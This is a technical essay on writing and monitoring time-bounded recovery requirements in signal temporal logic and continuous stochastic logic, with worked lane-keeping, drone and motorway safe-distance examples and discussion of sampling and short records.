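# Time-bounded recovery specifications in continuous-time and signal temporal logics

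## What a recovery deadline asks of a system

A time-bounded recovery specification allows a system to leave its normal operating condition but requires it to return within a stated time. Engineers write such requirements for vehicles, circuits and computer clusters because disturbances will eventually disrupt these systems however they are designed. Here, φ is the condition to be restored and α is the recovery deadline, the longest time φ may stay violated. Stronger versions add a durability bound β, the shortest time φ must then remain true. Signal temporal logic (STL) gives these requirements an exact meaning for recorded or predicted trajectories, and continuous stochastic logic (CSL) does so for random processes.

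Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use lane keeping by an autonomous vehicle as their motivating example. When a neighbouring car crowds the vehicle and makes it cross the line, the requirement "always in the lane" becomes false and stays false, however well the vehicle behaves afterwards. Suppose that in two two-minute recordings the vehicle leaves its lane at the 12-second mark, but it returns after one second in the first and after a minute in the second. "Always in the lane" is false of both drives and "back in the lane at some point" is true of both, so neither requirement distinguishes them. A requirement to return within three seconds does, because only the first drive meets it.

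### Why a deadline can fail a test

Computer scientists sort requirements into safety ("nothing bad happens") and liveness ("something good eventually happens"). *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave liveness a formal definition and showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that makes the property true. "Eventually recovers" meets this definition because any log of a vehicle outside its lane, however long, can be extended by one second in which the vehicle is back. A tester therefore can't refute the requirement with a finite log.

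With a three-second deadline, the one-minute drive fails at the 15-second mark, and nothing that happens later can change that. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributed this to the "liveliness" of time. The clock keeps running, so the deadline is bound to arrive, which gives a bounded response many characteristics of safety. A finite record can also confirm that the vehicle recovered from one particular violation, but not that it will recover from every violation in an unlimited future. A single missed deadline would refute that broader claim.

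According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some number of steps", without knowing the number, and often find a liveness guarantee unacceptable unless the wait has a bound. Its remedy is a "prompt" version of the operator, which requires a bound to exist. A recovery deadline also fixes the number, so a tester can measure whether the system recovered in time.

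### Signals and signal temporal logic

A signal is a real-valued quantity, or several, recorded or predicted over time. Mathematically it is a function ξ that gives a list of numbers for each time t. For the vehicle, let y(t) be the distance in metres from the centre of the lane to the centre of the car, and v(t) the speed in metres per second. Suppose the car is inside its lane whenever y lies between −0.8 and 0.8. An STL formula is true or false of a signal at a given time t, and there are six basic forms:

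- A predicate compares a number computed from the signal with a constant. The predicate |y| ≤ 0.8 is true when the car is in its lane; it serves as φ in the rest of the list.
- "Not", written ¬φ, is true when φ is false: the car is out of its lane.
- "And", written φ ∧ (v ≤ 30), is true when both parts are: the car is in its lane and doing at most 30 metres per second.
- "Until", written (v ≤ 20) U[0,3] φ, is true when the car is in its lane at some moment within the next three seconds and keeps to 20 metres per second or less up to that moment.
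- "Eventually", written F[0,3] φ, is true when the car is in its lane at some moment in the next three seconds.
- "Always", written G[0,10] φ, is true when the car is in its lane throughout the next ten seconds.

The formula φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, read "φ₁ until φ₂", is true at time t if φ₂ is true at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ₁ is true at every moment from t up to, but not including, t′. "Eventually" and "always" can be defined from until. "Eventually φ" is an until whose first condition is trivially true, and "always φ" means that "eventually ¬φ" is false over the same interval.

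Definitions of until differ slightly in whether φ₁ must hold at t itself. Chen and colleagues require this, but Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, use a "strict" until, which excludes the present instant. If φ₁ is "the hazard lights are on" and the lights come on immediately after t, the strict until can be true when the other is false. Chen and colleagues also use time that advances in equal steps, whereas Maler and Ničković use continuous time.

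Every interval counts from the moment at which the formula applies, and this is what lets operators nest. At the 12-second mark, F[0,3] φ concerns seconds 12 to 15, so it is true of the one-second drive and false of the one-minute drive. Putting "always" in front gives

G[0,117] F[0,3] φ.

Applied at the start of the recording, this formula requires that for every moment up to second 117, the car is in its lane at some point in the following three seconds. No excursion can therefore last longer than three seconds. The recording must cover the sum of the upper limits, 117 + 3 = 120 seconds. A formula whose intervals all have finite upper limits needs only a finite stretch of signal, so a finite record like the one in the previous section can be enough to evaluate it.

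The formula is too permissive, because a car that clips the edge of its lane for a tenth of a second every three seconds satisfies it. Chen and colleagues exclude such behavior by adding the durability bound β in a formula called the resilience atom, which they build from until and always.

Circuit designers met the same need earlier. Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal x whose absolute value must always be less than 6. When a trigger switches on, |x| must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. In STL this is

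G( |x| < 6 ∧ (↑trigger → F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1)) ),

where ↑trigger marks the instant of switching on and the arrow means "if … then". Here α is 600 and β is 300. The recovery requirement sits inside a plain safety requirement: x may leave the narrow band around zero for a while, but it may never reach 6. A sensible specification for the vehicle would have the same shape, with a short absence from the lane permitted and a collision never permitted. Recovery within three seconds is little comfort if the car hit something in the second of them.

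### Random processes and the chance of recovering in time

An engineer can check an STL formula against a trajectory from a log or a simulator without knowing how the system produced it. Deciding whether a computer cluster needs a second repair crew, however, means estimating how likely a timely repair is across all the ways future failures might unfold. This requires a probabilistic model of the system, and CSL uses the continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC).

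A continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) has a finite set of states and, for each pair of states, a rate at which the process jumps from one to the other. Labels mark states with properties such as "up" or "failed". *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (Nielsen, Nielson and colleagues, 2012) describes a CTMC as an ordinary step-by-step Markov chain in which the time between steps is exponentially distributed, with a rate that depends on the current state. If the rates out of a state add up to E, the probability of leaving that state within time t is 1 − e^(−Et).

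Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, work this out for a queue that holds up to three jobs. Jobs arrive at rate 3/2, and the server completes them at rate 3. When the queue is empty, only an arrival can occur, so the exit rate E is 3/2, and the chance of leaving the empty state within 2 time units is 1 − e^(−3), about 0.950. With one job waiting, either an arrival or a completion can occur next. The total rate is 4.5, and the completion comes first with probability 3/4.5, or two thirds.

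The exponential distribution has no memory, which matters for modelling recovery. If a repair time is exponential, a technician who has worked for an hour is no nearer to finishing than one who has just arrived. The distribution is therefore a poor model of a reboot that always takes ten minutes. Nielsen and colleagues describe the usual remedy, due to A. K. Erlang, which is to split the delay into several exponential stages so that the current stage partly records progress. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that such constructions can approximate general distributions as closely as one likes, though each extra stage adds states to the model.

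In the queue, about 5% of waits last longer than 2 time units, and lengthening the period shrinks that share but never removes it. A chain may therefore be certain to recover eventually but not certain to recover by any given deadline α, which is why a useful CSL requirement sets a probability threshold below 1. In one example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the system must complete its recovery between one and two hours after a shutdown, without a further failure, with probability greater than 0.75.

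We can therefore use STL to check whether a given trajectory recovered in time, and CSL to find the probability of recovery in time. A thousand drives with prompt recoveries don't show what happens under a disturbance that none of them contained. A computed probability of 0.95 covers every path through the model, but its accuracy depends on the model's transition rates. A signal also records how far the car strayed, while a CTMC might have a single "out of lane" state that doesn't include the distance.

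### Where the two logics came from

STL came out of chip design. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced it in 2004, when digital circuits had mature verification tools and analog ones did not. In a later overview, they describe engineers checking analog designs with waveform calculators and hand-written scripts, on simulations that could take hours or days to cover a few nanoseconds of circuit behaviour. The real-time logics MTL and MITL already allowed time intervals on "until", but their basic statements were true-or-false propositions. STL added numerical predicates such as |x| < 1. Maler and Ničković built a monitoring tool based on STL and applied it to a flash memory and a memory interface.

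In 1996, Aziz, Sanwal and colleagues defined CSL in *Verifying Continuous Time Markov Chains* and argued that checking it is decidable, meaning that some procedure always halts with the correct yes or no. Such a procedure must compare the probability of a timed behaviour in a CTMC, which is a sum of exponentials, with a rational threshold such as 0.03. If the two numbers could be exactly equal, ever finer approximation might never settle which is larger. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, from transcendental number theory, rules out equality except in cases where a direct algebraic check works, so a fine enough approximation always decides the others. In their worked example, a small chain has to move from one output to another within 4 seconds with probability above 0.03. The probability is less than 1/45 (about 0.022), so the formula is false.

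A decision procedure of this kind is far from a usable tool. Zhang, Jansen and colleagues report in *Efficient CSL Model Checking Using Stratification* (2012) that its complexity can grow faster than exponentially with the size of the formula. In 2000, Christel Baier, Boudewijn Haverkort, Holger Hermanns and Joost-Pieter Katoen gave a practical alternative, a polynomial-time approximation for formulas in which each timed behaviour involves a single until, which includes "recover by the deadline". The journal account, *Model-checking algorithms for continuous-time Markov chains* (2003), also treats the long-run share of time a system spends in a given condition. The 1996 procedure later turned out to give wrong answers on some chains. Zhang and colleagues restored the decidability result by first transforming the chain into an equivalent one on which the procedure is correct.

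### Recovery deadlines and AI that controls physical systems

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems in critical roles should carry a quantitative safety guarantee made from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification, relative to the model. A recovery deadline could serve as the specification, particularly where a learned controller steers a physical system through disturbances that make "never leave φ" impossible to prove. Their autonomous car example could include such a deadline, since its specification is a partly ranked rulebook whose rules may be temporal-logic formulas, with a smaller core of rules for a backup system to maintain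 when the car leaves the scenarios its designers modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that is about 0.97 over a recovery window of 30 steps and less than 0.0001 over 10,000 steps. A slightly wrong model therefore only slightly weakens a guarantee about one recovery, but this bound gives almost no assurance about every recovery in a long deployment.

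## Writing "return in time and stay there" as a formula

An engineer who wants a car back in its lane within three seconds, and in it for at least five seconds after that, can choose among several short STL formulas. They look alike but give different verdicts on quite ordinary drives. Chen and colleagues compare their resilience atom with three older patterns:

- Always φ, written G φ, is true when φ never fails.
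- Bounded response, written G(¬φ → F[0,α] φ), is true when every failure of φ gives way to φ within α.
- Stabilisation, written F[0,α] G[0,β) φ, is true when φ holds without a break for β, starting at some moment within the next α.
- The resilience atom, written R(α,β)(φ), stands for (¬φ) U[0,α] G[0,β) φ. It is true when φ stays false up to some moment within the next α and then holds without a break for β.

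The interval [0,β) includes 0 but not β. With one reading per second and β = 5, it covers five readings, the current one and the next four.

### Five short drives

Suppose each drive below has one reading per second, from second 0 to second 16. As before, φ means that the car is in its lane. The deadline α is 3 and the durability bound β is 5. "Always" covers seconds 0 to 9, which leaves enough of the record to evaluate the formula inside it. Stabilisation and the atom have no "always" in front, so they apply at second 0 only.

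| Drive | Seconds out of lane | Always φ | Bounded response | Stabilisation | Atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt return | 0 and 1 | false | true | true | true |
| Flicker | all except 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 | false | true | false | false |
| Overshoot | 0 and 2 | false | true | true | false |
| Late exit | 6 to 16 | false | false | true | true |
| Slow return | 0 to 4 | false | false | false | false |

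Always φ is false of all five drives. Bounded response separates the prompt return from the slow one, but it does not require φ to last, so it is also true of the flicker drive, in which the car is in its lane for five of the 17 readings and never for two in a row.

Stabilisation and the atom both contain that requirement, and both are false of the flicker drive. Both are also true of the late exit, in which the car leaves its lane at second 6 and never returns. The car is in its lane at second 0 and stays there for six readings, which is enough to make both formulas true whatever happens later. To cover a whole drive, either pattern needs an "always" in front of it, though adding one to the atom is harder than it seems.

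### Only the first return counts

Stabilisation and the atom have different truth values on the overshoot drive. The car is outside its lane at second 0, inside at second 1, outside again at second 2, and inside from second 3 onwards. Stabilisation is true because an unbroken run of five readings inside the lane starts at second 3, just within the deadline. The atom is false because neither return qualifies. The return at second 1 lasts only one reading, and the return at second 3 would qualify only if the car had been outside its lane at every earlier reading, but it was inside at second 1.

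In any signal, if φ is false at every reading before t′ and true at t′, then t′ is the first reading at which φ is true, so the atom never has more than one candidate for the moment of recovery. A signal may contain several recovery episodes, each consisting of a violation of φ and its restoration. Any lasting restoration that starts by α makes stabilisation true, but only the first restoration can make the atom true. Chen and colleagues chose this restriction because they wanted to give the formula a score recording how fast the signal recovered and how long φ then stayed true, and with several episodes it would be unclear which one to measure.

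That is a good reason for a scoring system, but it has the odd effect that an extra second in the lane can turn a pass into a failure. Suppose the car is outside its lane at seconds 0, 1 and 2 and inside from second 3 onwards. The atom is true of this drive. If the car is also inside its lane at second 1, which gives the overshoot drive, the atom is false. Changing a reading from "out" to "in" never makes any of the other three patterns false.

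Whether this is a defect depends on the system. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that steers aggressively, re-enters the lane quickly and then overshoots. A passenger might well prefer one slower return, so the atom is a reasonable requirement there. If a server answers one request halfway through a reboot, the brief early success does no harm, and stabilisation seems the better requirement. The atom is stricter because any signal that satisfies it also satisfies stabilisation with the same α and β.

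The atom also depends on the definition of "until" given earlier, in which the first condition need not hold at t′. *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues) defines STL so that the first condition must hold at t′ too. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) also includes t′ in its numerical version of until. Under that convention, the atom would require the car to be outside its lane and inside it at the same moment, so no signal could satisfy it. Anyone who copies the formula into a monitoring tool should first test it on a trace that ought to pass.

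### "Always" outside the atom or inside it

Chen and colleagues build a small specification language, STL-based Resiliency Specifications (SRS), on this atom. Its simplest formulas are the atoms R(α,β)(φ), where φ can be any STL formula. Larger formulas combine atoms using "not", "and" and "until", from which "or", "eventually" and "always" are defined as usual. A designer can therefore give two conditions their own deadlines, for example by joining R(3,5)(φ₁) and R(10,60)(φ₂) with "and".

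SRS and STL can express exactly the same requirements. Every SRS atom is an STL formula by definition. Conversely, any STL formula φ is equivalent to the atom R(0,1)(φ), because a deadline of 0 means the recovery must occur at the present reading, and a duration of 1 requires φ to hold only at that reading. SRS adds scoring that starts from the atoms and works upwards.

In SRS, an "always" can go in front of the atom or inside it, and Chen and colleagues stress that the two formulas differ. G R(α,β)(φ) applies the atom to φ at every moment of an interval. In R(α,β)(G φ), the system must restore the condition "φ holds throughout the interval", and the formula concerns the first moment when that condition becomes true.

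Their simulated delivery drone shows how much the placement of "always" matters. The drone's load made it climb in an unstable spiral, and it repeatedly came within 1.5 metres of a building. It had four seconds to regain that clearance. With "always" outside the atom, each recovery is timed separately, and the slowest took 4.25 seconds, just over the deadline. With "always" inside, the drone must regain the clearance and keep it for the rest of the 130-second flight, which it did only after 77.3 seconds, more than a minute late.

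Chen and colleagues consider the version with "always" outside more useful, but the version with "always" inside has at least one familiar use. For any condition ψ, the atom R(α,1)(ψ) is true when ψ stays false until some moment no later than α and is true at that moment, which is equivalent to F[0,α] ψ. Replacing ψ with G[0,β) φ gives F[0,α] G[0,β) φ, the stabilisation pattern. Stabilisation is therefore the atom R(α,1)(G[0,β) φ), in which the system must restore "φ for a duration of β" instead of φ. This explains the two verdicts on the overshoot drive. The visit to the lane at second 1 restores φ but not "φ for five readings", so it makes R(3,5)(φ) false and has no effect on stabilisation.

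### Does "always R" cover each recovery?

The late exit showed that the atom needs an "always" in front to cover a whole drive. Chen and colleagues say that G R(α,β)(φ) can be understood as enforcing the requirement for each recovery episode in the interval, but a single trace is enough to show that the definitions don't support this reading.

Keep α = 3 and β = 5, and suppose φ is true at readings 0 to 9, false at readings 10 and 11, and true at readings 12 to 25. There is one violation. The system repairs it in two steps, and φ then holds for the remaining 14 readings. If "always R" enforced the requirement for each recovery, it would be true of this trace. Checking it over readings 0 to 15 means evaluating the atom at each of them:

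| Readings | What happens to φ | R(3,5)(φ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | true now and at the next four readings | true |
| 6 to 9 | true now, but false at reading 10, which is at most four readings away | false |
| 10 and 11 | false now, true from reading 12 for more than five readings | true |
| 12 to 15 | true now and at the next four readings | true |

The atom is false at readings 6 to 9, so "always R" is false of the trace, even though nothing has gone wrong yet at those readings. If φ is true at a reading, ¬φ is false there, so that reading is the only candidate for t′. The atom then reduces to G[0,β) φ, which requires the system to keep φ true for β.

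The problem extends beyond traces with an awkwardly placed violation. Suppose β is at least 2 and the atom is true at every reading in the interval. If φ holds at one reading, the atom requires it to hold at the next, and so on to the end of the interval. Once φ has been true in the interval, it therefore can't fail there again. "Always R" allows a violation only if it was already under way when the interval began. If φ is true at the start, "always R" is equivalent to "always φ" over a slightly longer interval, which is the requirement that Chen and colleagues set out to relax.

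The repair is to apply the atom only where φ is false:

G(¬φ → R(α,β)(φ)).

In the trace, φ is false only at readings 10 and 11. The atom is true at both, so this guarded form is true. Among the five drives in the earlier table, it is true only of the prompt return. "Always R" has the same truth values on those five drives, because none of them has a prompt and lasting recovery from a violation that began partway through. A test suite of such drives would not distinguish the two formulas.

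SRS can express the guarded form without any extension. "If ¬φ then R(α,β)(φ)" means the same as "φ or R(α,β)(φ)", and φ is equivalent to R(0,1)(φ), so the guarded form becomes

G(R(0,1)(φ) ∨ R(α,β)(φ)).

The mistake is natural because the guard is redundant in bounded response. Wherever φ is true, F[0,α] φ is also true, so G(¬φ → F[0,α] φ) is equivalent to G F[0,α] φ, the form used earlier in the lane-keeping example. The atom R(α,β)(φ) lacks this property, since it can be false when φ is true.

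"Eventually" has the opposite problem. Chen and colleagues describe F R(α,β)(φ) as enforcing the requirement for some recovery episode, but the formula is true whenever φ holds for a duration β somewhere in the interval. It is therefore true of the late exit, in which the car never recovers. The formula F(¬φ ∧ R(α,β)(φ)) would require an actual recovery.

The problem appears in their worked examples. In one, a signal x should return above zero within one step and stay there for two. Their method picks out three worst-case moments in the first 20 steps, but at one of these, step 5, x is above zero and about to drop, so this is the last reading before a violation rather than a recovery. In the other example, a drone never rose above its 120-metre height limit, yet they report a worst-case recovery episode for that limit at the final reading of the flight, where the record ends before the drone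 can stay within the limit for another four seconds. In the later work on control, Chen and colleagues again interpret "always R" as the worst-case episode, but their controller doesn't depend on this interpretation because it optimises a single atom, evaluated from the present moment.

The guarded form evaluates the atom at every reading of a violation, but only the first reading affects the result. If φ returns within α of the first reading and lasts, it also does so within α of any later reading in the same violation. If a violation is already in progress when the interval begins, α is measured from the start of the interval, however long the violation has lasted.

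The guarded form also places no limit on the number of violations. With α = 3 and β = 5, a car could alternate between three seconds out of its lane and five seconds in it for the whole drive and still satisfy the formula, despite being out of its lane three eighths of the time. In general, the permitted share of time in violation is α/(α + β). Keeping that share to 1% with a three-second deadline requires β = 297 seconds. A designer who finds that too long to require after each violation would need a separate limit on how often violations occur.

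### A deadline for restoring a safe distance

Engineers already use a recovery deadline to check how cars follow one another on German motorways. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) combines the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions into rules that a program can check. One rule requires a car to keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to avoid a collision even if that vehicle stops suddenly. When another vehicle cuts into the gap, the car behind must restore a safe distance within a set time, t_c, from the start of the cut-in. The paper sets t_c to three seconds.

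They write the rule in metric temporal logic (MTL), a forerunner of STL. With shorter names for its conditions, the formula is

G( (ahead ∧ ¬O[0,t_c] cut-in starts) → safe distance ).

"Ahead" means the other vehicle is in front of the car and in the same lane. The operator O, read "once", is the past-time counterpart of "eventually", so O[0,3] is true if its condition held at some moment in the past three seconds. The car must therefore always be at a safe distance from any vehicle ahead of it unless that vehicle began to cut in during the past three seconds.

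None of the four patterns has this shape. The rule grants an exemption based on the recent past instead of setting a future deadline, so a monitor can decide at each moment whether the car is complying, without waiting. It also needs no durability bound, because once the exemption expires, the distance must be safe at every moment while the other vehicle stays ahead, unless that vehicle cuts in again. A car that restored the gap for an instant and then lost it would satisfy bounded response but break this rule. The rule is more lenient than the atom in allowing overshooting within the three seconds. The exemption depends on what another driver did rather than on the violation itself, so a driver who creeps too close gets no grace period.

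Maierhofer and colleagues calculate the safe distance in metres as

v²/(2a) − v_p²/(2a_p) + v·t_d,

where v is the speed of the car, v_p is the speed of the vehicle ahead, a and a_p are the hardest braking each can manage, and t_d is the reaction time. They set a to 10 metres per second squared, a_p to 10.5 and t_d to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second, the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11.1 metres.

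Suppose a vehicle cuts in 8 metres ahead at that speed. If the car behind immediately brakes at 1 metre per second squared, then after one second it is doing 29 metres per second, the gap has grown to 8.5 metres and the safe distance has shrunk to 7.9, so the car has complied with two seconds to spare. The deadline is much harder to meet if the other vehicle cuts in at 25 metres per second and holds that speed. The safe distance then starts at 24.2 metres, and braking at 2 metres per second squared is too weak to restore it within three seconds, but braking at 3 is enough. A companion rule against unnecessary braking treats anything harder than 2 as abrupt, but it exempts a car that has lost its safe distance, so the two rules don't conflict here.

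The definition of a cut-in leaves a small loophole. A vehicle is cutting in when it occupies more than one lane, overlaps the lane of the car behind and points towards the middle of that lane. If it weaves along the line between two lanes, it begins a new cut-in each time it turns back towards the car's lane, which restarts the three seconds. The car behind could then remain too close for as long as the weaving continued.

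Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Only 62.92% complied with the safe-distance rule, the lowest rate among the eight rules they tested individually, while 77.92% complied with the speed-limit rule. The safe-distance figure counts ordinary tailgating together with slow responses to a cut-in, and each recording lasts only several seconds, so the figure doesn't measure how well drivers recover.

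Later systems apply the rule to plans before a car carries them out. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the safe-distance rule to check driving decisions that a large language model proposes. It keeps traffic rules in a separate verification step because the model might misinterpret them in a prompt. Lin and colleagues translate the cut-in rule into STL, including its three-second limit, and use the formula to repair planned trajectories. In one motorway example, a plan would have broken the safe-distance rule after 2.6 seconds and a speed rule shortly afterwards. Their program kept the first 2.4 seconds and planned braking from there. It found the repair in 127 milliseconds, while two planners that started from scratch took 1.4 and 1.7 seconds.

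To speed up the search, Lin and colleagues simplify the rule in a way that affects recovery. The rule is satisfied if, at every moment, at least one of four conditions holds: the distance is safe, the car is not behind the other vehicle, the two are not in the same lane, or a cut-in began within the past three seconds. The simplified version requires the same condition to hold for the whole plan. A car that uses its three-second exemption and then keeps a safe distance satisfies the rule but not the simplified version, because it switches from one condition to another. They argue that such switches are uncommon over short planning horizons. That is doubtful for this rule, because their motorway plans cover four seconds and an exemption that begins with the plan runs out after three. They reduce the effect by dropping the requirement between the start of the repair and the first violation.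 Because their program checks that a repaired plan complies with the rules before returning it, the simplification can make the program miss an acceptable plan but can't make it return one that breaks the rule.

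## Continuous time, sampling and the end of the record

The five drives were lists of readings, and if φ holds anywhere in a list, there is a first reading at which it holds. Chen and colleagues define the resilience atom for signals of this kind and expect it to extend easily to continuous time, because STL is already defined there. However, the atom can fail on a very simple continuous signal.

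### A recovery with no first instant

Let x(t) = t − 1 and let φ be x > 0. The atom (¬φ) U[0,α] G[0,β) φ is false at time 0 for every α, even though the signal crosses zero at time 1 and stays positive afterwards. For the atom to be true, φ must be true at some time t′ and false at every earlier time. No such t′ exists, because φ is true exactly on (1, ∞), so whenever it is true at t′, it is also true halfway between 1 and t′. If φ is x ≥ 0 instead, it is true on [1, ∞), so t′ = 1 works and the atom is true once α is at least 1.

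An engineer could easily run into this problem. Maler and Ničković's circuit requirement, that |x| drop below 1 within 600 time units, uses a strict inequality. They wrote it as stabilisation, which needs no first instant because any moment shortly after the crossing will do. If they had written it as an atom, it would be false of every continuous signal that starts outside the band. Sampling more often doesn't expose the problem. With n readings per time unit, x(t) = t − 1 has its first positive reading at 1 + 1/n. For every n, the discrete atom is true whenever α ≥ 1 + 1/n, while the continuous atom remains false.

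One repair is to assume that every interval on which φ is true includes its left end. The discrete signals of Chen and colleagues already meet this assumption, because each value lasts until the next reading, so φ holds on intervals such as [2, 5). If a tool joins the readings with straight lines, the signal becomes continuous, and a strict inequality can again hold on an interval that excludes its left end. A designer can avoid this by building φ only from ≤ and ≥, but negation needs care, because ¬(x ≥ 0) is the strict inequality x < 0.

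The other repair changes the formula to (¬φ) U[0,α] G(0,β) φ, so that φ has to hold immediately after t′ but not at t′. In the example, t′ = 1 then works for both x > 0 and x ≥ 0. This version is suitable only for continuous time. With one reading per second and β = 5, the interval (0, 5) covers the four readings after t′, so t′ can be the last reading outside the lane. A car that is outside the lane at seconds 0 to 3 and returns at second 4 would meet a three-second deadline. With β = 1, the interval contains no readings, so every signal satisfies the formula.

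In continuous time, φ and R(0,1)(φ) are also no longer equivalent, because R(0,1)(φ) requires φ to hold for a whole time unit instead of at one reading. The SRS version of the guarded form, G(R(0,1)(φ) ∨ R(α,β)(φ)), would then be false just before any violation, when φ is true but will become false within one time unit. Writing the guard directly, as G(¬φ → R(α,β)(φ)), avoids this problem.

### Left-open intervals in dense-time logics

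Researchers who work on logics for continuous, or "dense", time often accept left-open intervals. In *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, Alur, Feder and Henzinger introduced metric interval temporal logic (MITL), a forerunner of STL. They describe a behaviour as a series of states, each occupying an open, half-open or closed interval, with neighbouring intervals fitting together without a gap. The recovery to x > 0 is therefore allowed. This freedom is useful because a state that lasts for a single instant can represent an event. They exclude signals that change infinitely many times within a finite time, which could also have no first recovery.

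Maler and Ničković split a signal into isolated points and the open segments between them. Their ↑ operator covers both kinds of onset. The formula ↑φ is true at t if φ is false at t and true just afterwards, or if φ is true at t and false just before. If x rises through zero at time 1, ↑φ is therefore true at time 1 whether φ is x > 0 or x ≥ 0.

*Revisiting MITL to Fix Decision Procedures* (Roohi and Viswanathan, 2019) used the left-open case to show that the decision procedures of Alur and colleagues were wrong. If p is true up to and including time c, and q is true at every later moment, then "p until q" is false because q has no first moment, so its negation should be true. The procedures rewrite the negation using another operator, "release", but under the accepted definition of release the rewritten formula was also false. The error went unnoticed for more than 20 years. Roohi and Viswanathan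 corrected the definition and checked many of their results with a computer proof system.

Some verification tools work with a list of timestamped events instead of a signal. *MITL Model Checking via Generalized Timed Automata and a New Liveness Algorithm* describes this as the practice of current timed-automata tools. If each recovery is an event with its own timestamp, there is always a first recovery. But someone has to choose the timestamp, and Roohi and Viswanathan point out that when p is true exactly on [0, c], there is no first time at which p is false.

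### What readings can miss

A monitor usually has only samples of the continuous signal. If it reads a car's position once a second and the car is out of its lane from 4.2 to 4.8 seconds, the readings at 4 and 5 seconds both show the car in its lane, and the monitor misses the violation. The car can also leave the lane between samples during a stay that seems to satisfy β, or return between samples before the first return that the monitor detects.

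Even when no change is hidden between samples, the measured times are uncertain by up to one step. Suppose the car is out of the lane at three readings in a row and in it at the readings just before and after. It may have left just after the last good reading and returned just before the next one, so the violation could have lasted almost four seconds, or barely more than two. Pandya (2008) gives the general bound, that a sampled duration differs from the true one by less than a step, and adjusts the intervals in a formula to compensate. "Until" over [2, 4] becomes "until" over [3, 3] in a strict version and over (1, 5) in a lenient one. With α = 3, two bad readings in a row therefore indicate a timely return and four indicate a late one, but three are consistent with either.

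The drone simulation of Chen and colleagues had 20 readings per second, so its slowest recovery was five sampling steps late, too many for sampling error to explain. With readings one second apart, the durability bound G[0,5) covers five readings, but only four seconds separate the first from the last. Counting the fifth second assumes that the last value persists.

### When a verdict on samples carries over

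An engineer can rule out violations between samples if there is a known limit on how fast the signal can move. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, assume a function E such that the signal never moves farther than E(d) in a time d. If Δ is the longest gap between samples, the samples must satisfy the formula with a margin greater than E(Δ). They must also satisfy a stricter version of the formula, in which the interval for "eventually" or "until" shrinks by Δ at each end and the interval for "always" grows by Δ at each end. Every interval must be wide enough to contain a sample, and a sampling step shorter than a third of the narrowest interval ensures this. If the samples meet these conditions and the record is long enough, the continuous signal satisfies the original formula.

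Suppose the car moves sideways at no more than 0.5 metres per second and the monitor reads its position every 0.1 seconds. The car can move at most 0.05 metres between readings, so a reading with |y| below 0.75 guarantees that it stays within the 0.8-metre limit until the next one. For stabilisation with α = 3 and β = 5, the monitor searches for a moment t′ between 0.1 and 2.9 seconds such that |y| is below 0.75 at every reading from 0.1 seconds before t′ to 5.1 seconds after it. If such a moment exists, the car returned within three seconds and stayed within the limit for five, including between readings.

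If one of those readings is 0.78, the margin is only 0.02 and the test is inconclusive. Fainekos and Pappas suggest sampling faster in such cases, and here a step shorter than 0.04 seconds would be enough. A smaller margin can sometimes be enough, since every instant is within half a step of a reading. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) uses a half-step margin in a related argument about controllers.

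This test can never certify an actual recovery under the resilience atom. The atom requires a reading outside the lane followed directly by one inside it, and the test requires each to be more than 0.05 metres from the limit, but the car can't move 0.1 metres between readings. Faster sampling doesn't help, because it shrinks the required margin and the possible movement together. The uncertainty is real, because a car close to the line could cross it several times between two readings, and the speed limit isn't enough to determine which return came first. An engineer who needs a guarantee in continuous time can certify stabilisation instead, or apply the test only to the durability part, G[0,β) φ, from a reading safely inside the lane.

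### Records that stop too soon

Fainekos and Pappas show why the length of the record matters. In their example, a signal ends at 2.4 seconds and is sampled every half second, so the monitor's last sample is at 2.0. There are no samples between 2.2 and 4.2 seconds, so "always p" over that window comes out vacuously true.

Recovery requirements are prone to this problem because a violation can begin at any time, including just before the record ends. The car may still be out of its lane with part of α left, or it may have returned but not yet stayed for β. Chen and colleagues extend a short record by repeating its last value, and they acknowledge that this can overstate recoverability or durability. It can also understate them, since a car that is outside its lane at the last reading never returns in the extended record.

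Maler, Ničković and Pnueli give a safer rule, under which a monitor declares a verdict only when every possible continuation of the record would lead to the same verdict. Until then, a three-valued monitor reports "inconclusive". The table applies both rules to the atom R(3,5)(φ) at second 0, with one reading per second.

| Readings so far | Last value repeated | Three-valued verdict |
|---|---|---|
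| out, out | false | inconclusive |
| out, in, in | true | inconclusive |
| out, in, out | false | false |
| out, out, out, out | false | false |
| out, in, in, in, in, in | true | true |

After "out, in, out", the atom is definitely false because the first return didn't last. Stabilisation would still be inconclusive, since the car could return at second 3 and stay. The atom always has a definite verdict by second 7, when a return at the deadline would have lasted for five readings. Early verdicts are useful in circuit design because a monitor can stop a slow simulation as soon as the outcome is certain, as Ničković notes in a thesis on monitoring.

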